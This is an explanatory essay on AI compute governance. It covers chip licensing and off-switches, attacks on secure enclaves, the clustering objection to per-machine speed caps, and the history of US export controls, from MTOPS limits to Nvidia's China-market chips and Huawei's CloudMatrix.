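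Petrie argues that offline licensing would probably be simpler because the chip would not have to recognise a particular kind of work. It would still be vulnerable to a mistake like Nvidia's. If a manufacturer signed a firmware version with a serious flaw, any chip that still accepted that version could use it indefinitely. Petrie proposes testing each release thoroughly and, if someone finds a flaw, having owners install a repaired version that permanently blocks the old one, but an owner who wants to escape the licence would have good reason to refuse the update.

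### The 2025 findings on protected computing

*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes a trusted execution environment as a sealed part of a processor that keeps data secret even from the company running the machine. The environment can also attest to the program it ran, and many proposals for AI regulation rely on these attestations.

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix announced TEE.fail, a physical attack on Intel's and AMD's secure enclaves. It gave them the secret keys that sign attestation reports. SC Media reported that these keys could also be used against Nvidia's version, and that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, puts the cost of the equipment at about $1,000. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses*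 names finance, defence contracting and AI among the industries that rely on this technology. In 2026, The Hacker News reported another physical weakness in the Intel and AMD protections.

This problem is more serious for attestation than for the licence check itself. A chip verifies a licence with the regulator's public key, which is not secret, but anyone who extracts a machine's private attestation key can sign false reports. The findings therefore count most against plans in which a regulator renews licences based on the machines' reports. The affected servers did not have the best enclosures, so the findings do not show that those enclosures would fail.

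### Making evasion costly or visible

Supporters of licensing reply that the lock does not have to be perfect. A person can play copied games after unlocking one console, but training a leading AI model takes thousands of chips. According to Petrie, the attacks that matter most are those that an attacker could apply cheaply to thousands of chips. A firmware flaw is dangerous because once one person finds it, everybody else can copy the attack. A physical attack requires delicate work on every chip, and some chips will not survive it.

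How much this helps depends on what it costs to unlock each chip. At the earlier price of about $31,000 each, 10,000 H100s cost $310 million. If unlocking each one cost $1,000, the owner would pay an extra $10 million, or 3 per cent, and would hardly notice. If it cost $31,000 in labour and ruined chips, the price of the cluster would double. Nobody has published a reliable figure for FlexHEG. Petrie and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether governments could defeat the best enclosures, or what it would cost them per device.

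Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, tries to raise that cost with thousands of small locks in each chip. Each lock controls a simple but essential function, such as directing data or adding numbers, and works independently:

1. When the chip is switched on, the lock's allowance is zero.
2. The lock generates a long random number, and the owner sends it to the regulator.
3. The regulator returns a licence that is valid only for that number.
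4. The lock checks the signature and increases its allowance, which then falls by one with each operation it permits.
5. At zero, the lock blocks the function it controls.

The random number changes every time, so an old licence cannot be reused. The regulator never has to send a shutdown signal, which a hidden chip with no internet connection would not receive. Each lock needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 locks would take up roughly 0.5 per cent of a chip the size of an H100. An attacker would have to defeat most of the locks without damaging the circuits next to them.

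Petrie designed this scheme mainly to stop a secret project with a billion dollars from using more than 10,000 chips without permission. A hostile government would be harder to stop because it might have helped design or make the chips. Thousands of identical locks would also share any flaw, so Petrie would mix several lock designs in each chip. Even then, anyone who stole the regulator's private keys could open all the locks. The scheme would also take years to reach new chips, and a mistake in the locks could stop legitimate work.

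Inspections also protect against tampering. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips and has tampered with 500 of them, leaving marks it cannot hide. An inspector who examines 60 chips chosen at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 500. The chance of being caught rises with the number of chips unlocked, so evasion on the scale needed for a large training run is the easiest to detect. CNAS considers tamper-evident chips sufficient where occasional inspections are possible, and estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate protection.

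Inspection works only if the inspector can reach the chips and the owner cares about being caught. Neither is true of a government that has left an agreement and openly has its engineers trying to break the locks. Koopmanschap and Barten rely less on the locks and would keep every AI chip in a monitored building, where inspectors could cut off the power to all of them at once. That would work against a company in a country that supports the rules, but it would do little against a government that had expelled the inspectors.

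### The dispute over kill switches

Buyers also have to trust the people who can stop their chips. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market. According to Fortune (2025), the regulator demanded that Nvidia explain "backdoor safety risks" and provide supporting documents. A backdoor is a hidden means of access, and a kill switch shuts a device down remotely.

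The regulator gave two main reasons, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. American lawmakers had called for exported chips to include location tracking, and American AI experts had said that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. These are reasons to worry about what the US government might require in future, but they are weak evidence that the H20 already contained a remote shutdown switch.

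An Nvidia spokesperson denied that the company's chips had backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote in Nvidia's post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that "NVIDIA GPUs do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." He pointed out that hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems use the chips. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) described the post as an attempt to reassure regulators and the public.

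Reber objected to controls that could disable a chip "without user knowledge and consent". An offline licence need not work that way, because the owner would know about it from the start, install each renewal and see when it was due to expire. CNAS also says its proposal requires no secret monitoring or insecure backdoors. But a Chinese company might not be reassured if its chips would stop in a week without a signature from Washington.

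CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft of the US Chip Security Act that would exclude consumer hardware, prohibit features that could disable a chip without due process, and postpone any decision about slowing chips down until after a feasibility study.

The FlexHEG designers would publish their design so that buyers could check it themselves. Buyers could also build each firmware update from published code and compare it with the one they received. Petrie suggests taking apart a random sample of finished chips and photographing the circuits to make sure the manufacturer has added nothing. This would be slow and expensive for a chip with 80 billion transistors, and it would require Nvidia to reveal a good deal about its designs to the country whose companies most want to compete with it.

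The dispute also weakens one of the main commercial arguments for licensing. Petrie and CNAS both hoped that manufacturers would accept licensing because the US government might then let them sell chips to more customers, including some in China. But those customers have the most reason to fear an American off-switch, and would probably accept one only if China held some of the keys.

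## The argument that clusters defeat a speed limit on each machine

Signed code and operating licences need a line between restricted and unrestricted machines, and the simplest is a per-machine cap. The clustering objection, that many slower machines together can exceed any such cap, has five premises:

1. Machines below the cap stay plentiful.
2. Their owner can network them.
3. The job divides among them without ruinous losses.
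4. The operation can stay hidden, or it is lawful and has no need to hide.
5. The regulator cannot lower the cap far enough to prevent this without crippling ordinary computing.

If all five premises are true, anyone with enough money can obtain a dangerous amount of computation despite the cap. The premise about networking is nearly certain for any machine with an internet connection. The other premises depend on numbers, especially how much computation is dangerous.

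### How many machines it takes

The speed of a cluster is:

combined speed = number of machines × speed of each × efficiency

Efficiency is the share of peak speed actually used, and multiplying the result by the running time gives the total computation.

Suppose the cap is 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is about a tenth of an H100 and roughly the speed of a good gaming graphics card. If a job uses 40 per cent of that, each machine performs 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Over ninety days, or 7.8 million seconds, one machine contributes about 3.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Completing a run of that size in ninety days would take about 3,200 machines, and a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 1.6 million.

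Some real models fall between these sizes. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) quotes estimates of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. The larger example is about the size of the biggest runs of 2025, judging by Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

An evader can also use fewer machines by waiting longer. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, assume that a developer would wait at most about 18 months, because the rest of the field keeps advancing.

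| Training run | Total FLOP | Machines, 90 days | Machines, 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed ban | 10²⁴ | 3,200 | 530 |
| GPT-4 (estimate) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 68,000 | 11,000 |
| GPT-5 (estimate) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 212,000 | 35,000 |
| Largest runs of 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 million | 260,000 |

None of these figures allows for time lost to the network. If the machines lose half their time to it, the evader needs twice as many of them. The loss tends to grow with the size of the cluster, so the bottom row is probably more optimistic than the top one.

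A medium-sized company could buy 530 gaming cards, or even 3,200. The 1.6 million machines would have a combined peak speed equal to that of about 160,000 H100s. That is only 1 per cent of Epoch AI's worldwide count, but the evader would have to acquire it in machines that each have about a tenth of an H100's peak speed.

### What each premise requires

The evader must be able to get as many machines as the job needs. An order for 1.6 million graphics cards would be hard for a manufacturer to overlook, but the evader could also borrow machines that people already own. Volunteers have long lent their home computers to Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the project's peak at 280,000 graphics chips and 4.8 million ordinary processors. Epoch AI calculates that a network of that speed could perform about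 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, twenty times the threshold of the proposed ban. This is an upper limit because it assumes that training would use the network's full speed. Kryś and colleagues warn that protein simulation and AI training make very different demands on a computer.

Whether losing work to the network defeats an evader depends on how many spare machines they have. An evader with 32,000 machines could lose nine-tenths of the machines' work this way and still reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. If an evader would need 1.6 million machines with no loss, the same nine-tenths loss would raise that to 16 million.

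If the law only caps each machine, a cluster of slow machines is legal, and its owner does not need to hide it. The premise about hiding matters only if the regulator also has a rule against large clusters or large training runs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, considers such a rule in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*. MIRI expects that inspectors who found one site might find evidence there of the others, even if the operators had disguised their internet traffic. It concludes that an illegal training project spread across several sites would be very unlikely to stay secret.

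MIRI is defending its own proposal, but the reasoning is sound as far as it goes. If each of 200 sites had an independent 1 per cent chance of discovery, inspectors would have an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one. An evader can make each site smaller and harder to notice, but then needs more sites.

The last premise, that the cap cannot go low enough, can be turned into a calculation. The regulator has to choose a cap that satisfies:

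cap < dangerous total ÷ (number of machines × efficiency × time)

To keep a million machines running at 40 per cent efficiency from reaching 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, the cap on each machine would have to be about 3.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s. The graphics processor in a recent phone is faster than that, so the premise is true in this case. But if the regulator only wanted to prevent runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the cap could be 500 times higher, at 1.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. That would affect the best gaming cards but not phones or most laptops.

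The lower cap would also be much harder to defend politically. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander answers critics who called a plan to track AI chips in America and China an "Orwellian dystopia". Such critics are easier to answer when the plan covers specialised chips than when it covers everyone's phone.

### Possible, easy or worthless

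People who make the clustering objection often conflate three conclusions: that evasion is possible, that it is easy, and that the cap is therefore worthless.

Somebody could almost certainly evade a speed limit on each machine by networking enough permitted machines to do a forbidden job. Kryś and colleagues describe start-ups that have trained models with about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) using chips on different continents connected by ordinary internet links.

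Evasion is easy only if the number of machines is modest, the losses are small and the risk of punishment is low. Under the same cap and with the same technology, these conditions may hold at 10²⁴ FLOP but not at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

To show that the cap is worthless, a critic must also show that the extra cost, delay and risk of discovery achieve nothing. Seferis and Fist compare evasion to the way criminals split a large bank payment into amounts too small for banks to have to report, and they call the AI equivalent "compute structuring". They would count their method as a success if it made a forbidden training run take three years or more, because by then leading models would have advanced and governments would have had time to react. They consider it infeasible to make such a run impossible.

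This standard is reasonable if the danger comes from having the best model in the world, but less reassuring if it comes from reaching a fixed level of ability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be about as dangerous if it arrived three years late, unless governments had used the time to prepare defences.

Seferis and Fist also assume that the evader rents chips from one of fewer than ten large cloud companies, which know their customers and share information about them. A regulator can therefore learn little from their analysis about somebody who buys slow machines and keeps them at home.

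### Berglas and Cogliati: much lower caps

In *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)* (2008, revised 2012), Anthony Berglas proposed making it illegal to produce faster computer chips. He argued that a small team of programmers anywhere might write the decisive software, whereas making advanced chips takes large investments and many kinds of specialist. He compared chips to nuclear fuel, which is much harder to make than the rest of a bomb.

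Berglas himself acknowledged that existing computers might already be powerful enough, particularly if someone combined them into supercomputers or botnets, which are groups of other people's computers that a criminal secretly controls. He roughly compared computers with the parts of the brain that understand speech, and estimated that a machine 10,000 times faster than a desktop would probably match a human brain. By that estimate, a perfectly efficient botnet of 10,000 desktops would be enough.

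Berglas therefore wanted to make new processors slower and destroy the existing ones. He suggested machines with a 10 MHz processor and one megabyte of memory, about as powerful as a 1990 desktop computer. He thought they could run nearly all useful software except games with elaborate graphics. He described them as a thousand times weaker than the computers of his day, so by his own estimate a botnet would need ten million of them instead of 10,000. That is a large improvement, but some real networks have included millions of machines, so the lower speed would not be enough by itself.

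Josh Cogliati (2025), in *Use computers as powerful as in 1985 or AI controls humans or ?*, proposes similar speed limits, along with limits on memory, storage and networking. Consumer machines would have 10 million FLOP/s, 512 kibibytes of memory and one or two floppy disks. They would normally stand alone, though Cogliati thinks a 1,200-bit-per-second modem could probably be allowed. People who accepted a licence restricting what they ran could have a machine with 1 billion FLOP/s and a gibibyte of memory, for work other than AI research. Cogliati would enforce these limits by closing the factories that make advanced chips.

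At 10 million FLOP/s, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days would take 32 billion machines, or about four for every person on Earth. The licensed machines are a hundred times faster, so 320 million of them would be enough. This is why Cogliati needs the licence as well as the cap.

The modem is an even bigger obstacle for an evader. The machines would have to exchange updates to the model, and a single update for a model with 10 billion parameters, at eight bits each, would take about two years to send. Each machine could also store only a tiny part of such a model. Cogliati's scheme would defeat clusters of the kind people build today, but largely by restricting memory and connections.

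Cogliati concedes that persuading people to give up their existing computers would be very hard, but would gladly exchange a computer with 24 gigabytes of memory for one with 512 kilobytes if that removed the danger.

Nobody knows whether such extreme limits are necessary. Cogliati's calculations suggest that a computer with less than two mebibytes of storage is very unlikely to support a dangerous artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. At the high end, Cogliati cites an estimate that simulating a whole human brain would take about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The dangerous level could be almost anywhere in between.

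Cogliati's later post, *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap*, points out that MIRI would restrict hardware starting at 15,840 trillion FLOP/s, the speed of 16 H100s, even though several people, including MIRI's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, have estimated that a high-end personal computer could probably run an AGI. MIRI's figure is about 1.6 billion times Cogliati's consumer limit. MIRI's limit applies to groups of chips, so the two are not direct alternatives, but the gap shows how little agreement there is about where the danger starts.

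### The recent dispute over distributed training

Since 2024, the argument has mostly been about distributed training, in which machines in several places train one model together. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published in Hyperdimensional by the AI policy writer Dean Ball, uses the argument to attack rules based on computing power. The US Commerce Department had proposed that data centres check the identity of customers who train large AI models. The rule would probably need a size threshold to spare small customers. Ball argued that publishing the threshold would give anyone who wanted to avoid the checks "precise instructions for how to do so", because they could divide the training run among several facilities and stay below the threshold at each.

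Ball was not sure this would work. Nobody knew whether developers could split a large training run between data centres with different owners or different kinds of chip, and he thought it unlikely that millions of home computers would ever train a leading model. But he expected progress because almost everyone in AI would benefit from it. Large companies cannot get enough electricity in one place, universities and start-ups have few chips of their own, and Chinese developers face American export controls. Ball feared that strict rules would have the same effect as the War on Drugs and drive AI development out of sight.

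Kryś and colleagues agree that the new methods make evasion much more feasible. When volunteers trained the model INTELLECT-1 over the internet, their machines exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, and an evader could wait longer between updates to hide the pattern. If the machines belonged to several cloud companies, the companies would struggle to detect the run without sharing information.

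But Kryś and colleagues still think computing power matters. Distributed training changes where the chips can be but doesn't reduce the number needed, so they expect export controls to remain useful. The largest companies can also adopt any improvement that small developers make, and they will still have far more chips.

In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* (2025), two compute governance researchers, Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who worked on the paper by Sastry and colleagues, said that the fears were overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough data centres to train a leading model, even across several sites, and governments can track their chip purchases. A secret project would still need large buildings, and construction crews to lay a great deal of fibre-optic cable between them. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI called it almost impossible to train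 a leading model on a network of ordinary computers, because the internet is too slow and unreliable.

Epoch AI's own 2025 review is less pessimistic about training over the internet. It found that training at the largest scale is probably technically feasible over ordinary connections, but that developers who work this way are unlikely to gather enough computing power this decade. Transformer mentions as another uncertainty that developers can spread out reinforcement learning more easily, because the chips exchange updates less often.

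Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides are considering training runs of different sizes. Heim and Pilz are probably right that nobody could secretly keep up with the leading companies, and doing so will get harder as those companies use more chips. But a fixed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP doesn't rise with the frontier. An evader could exceed it with a few thousand gaming-class machines, and Rahman finds that a developer could do so with clusters too small to require registration under MIRI's proposal. The case for relaxation is therefore strong if only the very largest models are dangerous, but weak if much smaller ones are too.

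### What counts as one machine

A speed limit on each machine assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a machine. If a law barred any computer from exceeding 10¹⁶ FLOP/s without approval, an inspector visiting a data centre full of H100s would have to decide what counts as one computer.

| If one machine is | Example | Peak FLOP/s | Within the cap? | How to get more computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
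| A chip | One H100 | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | Yes | Buy more chips |
| A server | Eight H100s | 7.9 × 10¹⁵ | Yes | Buy more servers |
| A rack | Four such servers | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ | No | Use more racks, each partly empty |
| A building | 300,000 H100-equivalents | 3 × 10²⁰ | No | Use many small buildings |
| A company | All its buildings | Higher still | No | Work with other companies |

The building in the table is about the size of Anthropic's site at New Carlisle, one of the largest that Epoch AI lists. If "machine" in the law means a chip or a server, a site like this obeys the cap, and its owner has not evaded anything, because the law never restricted total speed. Even "chip" needs a definition, since Nvidia makes its B300 from two pieces of silicon joined in one package.

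A rule about buildings would catch the site but would be easy to avoid. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* suggests that companies could put smaller data centres near power stations with spare electricity and run them as a single cluster. They would do this to get enough power, not to evade the rule. RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute* similarly notes that many European clusters are too small to train a leading model alone but could do so together. A rule about buildings would also catch companies it was not meant for, such as a cloud company whose building runs small jobs for a thousand unrelated customers.

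If the limit applies to each company, the cloud company faces the same difficulty, and volunteers who each own one computer are still free to combine them. Kryś and colleagues classify training by the number of sites and the number of parties involved. One company trained Grok 3 at one site. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 at several sites, which they call distributed training. Many contributors trained INTELLECT-1 at many sites, which they call decentralised training. A limit on each building could miss GPT-4.5 if each site was small enough, and a limit on each company could miss INTELLECT-1.

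Defining a machine as "all the chips working on one job" covers every case, but nobody can tell from a single chip how many others are working on the same job. A factory can build a speed limit into a chip without knowing who will buy it, but limiting the whole job would require someone to watch the connections between chips, inspect the sites or keep a record of the computation.

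## Export controls: what happened to earlier limits on machines and chips

The United States has twice limited the speed of individual machines or chips that companies could sell to certain countries, first for supercomputers and then, from 2022, for AI chips. Both times, buyers could combine several that were within the limit. These controls require a seller to get a government licence before shipping a faster machine or chip to a listed country, but they do not forbid anyone to own one. Officials can refuse the licence or attach conditions.

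### How the government rated a supercomputer

*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study for the US government, describes the early years of the policy. The United States and Japan agreed in 1984 to control supercomputer exports jointly. At first they kept a list of the ten or so fastest models. In 1991 they replaced it with a speed limit of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), slightly more than the peak speed of the Cray-1, a 1970s supercomputer.

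The MTOPS rating came from a machine's specifications, so nobody had to run a test program. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), which abolished the measure, also prints the old formula:

1. Find the fastest rate at which each processor can perform operations, in millions per second.
2. Multiply the rate by (1/3 + word length/96), where the word length is the number of bits in each number. A 64-bit processor keeps its full rating and a 32-bit one keeps two-thirds.
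3. Add the processors together, but discount every one after the fastest, because processors lose time when they exchange data.

If the processors shared one memory, each one after the first counted for 75 per cent of its own rating. If they had separate memories, the 2nd to the 32nd counted for 75 per cent, the 33rd to the 64th for 60 per cent, the 65th to the 256th for 45 per cent and any others for 30 per cent. Links slower than 20 megabytes per second could reduce these shares further. A machine with 100 processors of 1,000 MTOPS each, separate memories and fast links therefore had a rating of 59,650 MTOPS instead of 100,000.

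So the government knew in the 1990s that a fair rating had to account for the links between processors. But exporters combined processors into one rating only if specially designed hardware joined them. A hundred desktop computers on an office network had no combined rating, and a buyer could import them one at a time. Goodman and colleagues wrote that this rule avoided the problem of networked machines without resolving it.

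### A thousandfold increase in eleven years

The limit soon affected machines that nobody thought of as supercomputers. When President Clinton visited the workstation maker Silicon Graphics in 1993, an employee challenged him to raise it because the company's workstations were now too fast. The government raised the limit repeatedly. For buyers in countries such as China and Russia, it changed as follows:

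| Date | Speed above which an export needed a licence |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 MTOPS |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new measure |

Goodman and colleagues proposed setting the limit above the speed of computers that were too small, cheap and common to track, and below the speed that important military work required. In mid-1995 they put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS, and they found a group of military research uses that began at about 7,000. That left a narrow range, and they expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997.

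The limit rose mostly because ordinary processors got faster. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) cites "rapid technological advances in computing capability" as the reason for raising the limit to 85,000 MTOPS. The limit of 28,000 was just above the rating of an eight-processor server that manufacturers expected to sell widely within months. The table is poor evidence about clusters, because the government would have had to raise the limit even if nobody had built them.

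### Clusters of ordinary computers

Buyers' behaviour is better evidence. India's weather bureau received a Cray supercomputer in 1986, but with safeguards that kept Indian scientists away from it. Indian engineers responded by building their own machines from processors that anyone could buy. Their Param 8600, introduced in 1992, combined 64 processors for a peak of 1.5 billion FLOP/s, roughly eight times the export limit of the time. They later installed more than 30 Param machines, some in Germany, Canada and Britain. Engineers in Russia and China also built parallel machines from Western processors.

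Goodman and colleagues admitted that they had "only minimally considered" networks of ordinary computers, and recommended a separate study. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer judged export controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past" in the 1998 follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*. When the Bureau of Export Administration announced the follow-up, it listed the networking of smaller systems among the main developments.

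Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), were sceptical at first. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticises the 1995 study for calling computers uncontrollable without empirical evidence. GAO asked government agencies whether any country had secretly increased the power of imported computers, and they offered no examples. The known violations were simpler and involved 17 computers sent illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

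Two years later, GAO had changed its mind about the policy. Its *Export Controls* (2000) calls the control of individual machines "ineffective" because it could not stop a country from clustering slower ones. People had already used readily available parts to build clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit of 28,000. One of the clusters pictured in the report was at a research centre in India, which was in the same export category as China and Russia.

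Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, estimated that clustering added only 10 to 30 per cent to the cost of the computers. Datamation reported that in March 1999 IBM demonstrated a $150,000 cluster of 17 servers that matched a $5.5 million Cray supercomputer on one benchmark. The benchmark program drew realistic pictures, a task that is easy to divide among machines because each part of a picture can be computed separately.

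Clusters were worse at other work. Livermore found that they performed at most about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers. If that comparison is between machines with the same rating, a 70,000-MTOPS cluster did at most the work of a supercomputer rated at about 23,000 MTOPS, which would have been legal to export anyway. Running a cluster was also harder than building one. Without a manufacturer's software to schedule jobs and move data, staff had to do much of this by hand, although Livermore thought this would matter less in countries with plenty of cheap skilled labour. Some programs could not be divided among machines, and others, such as those used in battle, needed answers sooner than a cluster could produce them.

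Government departments still disagreed about clusters in 2002, when the limit rose to 190,000 MTOPS. The government justified the increase by saying that ten companies would soon be selling 32-processor servers of about that speed. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that only one of them was doing so. The State Department replied that this hardly mattered, because clusters had already made supercomputers impossible to control. But a Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had concluded that a cluster was not comparable to a single high-performance machine. GAO added that the higher limit would let countries buy computers that they had struggled to build.

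The Defense Department's view fits the performance figures better. Clusters had passed the limit in theoretical performance and on work that divided easily, but a purpose-built machine was still worth having for other work. The controls therefore still had some value, though much less than the official limit suggested.

### The 2006 measure left clusters out

In April 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, which counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more:

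adjusted peak performance = sum of (weight × peak speed) over all processors

The weight is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a whole list of numbers, and 0.3 for any other processor. The new limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second. A machine with ordinary processors could therefore reach 2.5 trillion FLOP/s without a licence, but a machine with vector processors could reach only 0.83 trillion. Officials wanted to concentrate on specialised machines, which few companies made and which officials considered more useful for military work.

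They chose 0.75 partly because Chinese clusters of ordinary computers were already on the list of the world's 500 fastest machines. The formula did not restrict such clusters, because under its instructions exporters do not calculate a combined figure for processors joined by local networks. The rules required licences for special equipment that linked computers at more than 1.25 gigabytes per second, but they exempted ordinary network cards. In 2000, experts had told GAO that controlling network hardware would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, because factories all over the world made it.

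### The A800, the H800 and DeepSeek

The Commerce Department tried a combined test when it restricted sales of AI chips to China in October 2022. A chip needed a licence if it met two conditions:

- its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number, was at least 4,800; and
- its links could carry at least 600 gigabytes per second to and from other chips.

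Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a speed figure of 4,992 (312 times 16), and its links carry exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same speed but links of 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it added the H800, a version of the H100 with its links cut from 900 gigabytes per second to 400. The H800's speed figure was about 15,800, more than three times the limit, but Nvidia could sell it freely because the controls covered only chips that met both conditions.

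The H800's slower links were a handicap only inside a server. The network between servers was already much slower, at about 50 gigabytes per second in each direction per chip, and the H800 could use the same network as the H100.

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek showed how much engineers could do with these chips. It reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s for 2.79 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each fragment of text and was trained on 14.8 trillion fragments. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per fragment gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a third of what the chips could have done in that time at their peak 16-bit speed, although DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in a faster 8-bit format.

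DeepSeek's engineers worked to reduce the time lost to communication. They arranged the training so that chips kept calculating while data was in transit, and avoided a common method that splits single calculations between chips and needs very fast links. They also limited the number of servers to which each fragment's data could go. They still had to reserve 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, or about 15 per cent, to move data.

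DeepSeek's success is good evidence that a moderate cut in link speed does not prevent large training runs. It is weaker evidence for the clustering objection, because the H800 had the same peak speed as the H100 for AI arithmetic, so DeepSeek did not have to replace each fast chip with several slow ones. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

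### Performance density

In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the condition about links. A speed figure of 4,800 was now enough by itself to require a licence, which stopped sales of the A800 and H800. To prevent buyers from replacing a few large chips with many small ones, the department also limited performance density:

performance density = speed figure ÷ area of the chip in square millimetres

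A data-centre chip with a speed figure of at least 1,600 needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more, and somewhat less dense chips came under lighter rules. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of about 19. If a manufacturer cut its design into four equal chips, each would have a speed figure of about 3,960, well under 4,800, but would still need a licence because its density would be the same.

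The rule does not cover chips with a figure below 1,600. If the manufacturer cut the design into ten, each chip would have a figure of 1,584 and be exempt whatever its density. Each would perform about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the same as the per-machine cap in the earlier example. A buyer could therefore build a large cluster from unrestricted chips, but would need ten times as many packages, boards and connections for the same peak speed.

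Nvidia responded with the H20, the chip over which China's internet regulator later summoned the company. At 148 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s, it has a speed figure of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, just inside the limits. Because the rule no longer limited link speed, Nvidia could give the H20 the full 900 gigabytes per second. It takes nearly seven H20s to match the peak speed of one H100, but H20s are easier to link together than H800s were. The US government has since changed the rules for the H20 and later chips several times.

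### Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company, offers the clearest example of many weaker chips doing the work of fewer strong ones. Its CloudMatrix 384, which it introduced in 2025, joins 384 of its own Ascend 910C chips so closely that software can treat them almost as one machine. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, compared it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which joins 72 chips in a single rack:

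| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| 16-bit speed of each chip | 780 trillion FLOP/s | 2,500 trillion FLOP/s |
| Combined peak speed | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Power | about 560 kW | about 145 kW |

Huawei's system uses more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's to get 1.7 times the speed. It draws 3.9 times the power, or 2.3 times as much for each operation, and fills 16 racks. Nvidia can join the chips in one rack with copper cables, but Huawei needed thousands of optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back. Press reports put the price at about $8 million, compared with roughly $3 million for the Nvidia system.

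The extra electricity is a smaller obstacle than it looks. The CloudMatrix draws about 320 kilowatts more than Nvidia systems with the same peak speed, which would draw about 240 kilowatts. At eight cents per kilowatt-hour, the difference costs around $220,000 a year, which is small compared with the purchase price. Getting enough chips is harder. SemiAnalysis reported that TSMC in Taiwan had made much of the silicon, and that Huawei had obtained it through an intermediary despite American restrictions.

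The 910C's speed figure of about 12,500 is also well above the American limit of 4,800, so the CloudMatrix did not get around that limit by using permitted chips. It shows that a skilled company can make up for chips a third as fast as its rival's. If a cap left only chips a tenth or a hundredth as fast, the network would have to do much more.

Huawei intends to take the approach much further. In September 2025 it announced the Atlas 950 SuperPoD for the fourth quarter of 2026, with 8,192 chips and 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers. Huawei said the machine would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's comparable system for 2026 and, by Huawei's count, about 57 times as many processors. It would occupy 160 cabinets and about 1,000 square metres. Huawei also announced a cluster of 64 such machines, with more than 500,000 chips.

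### Selling abroad and computing at home

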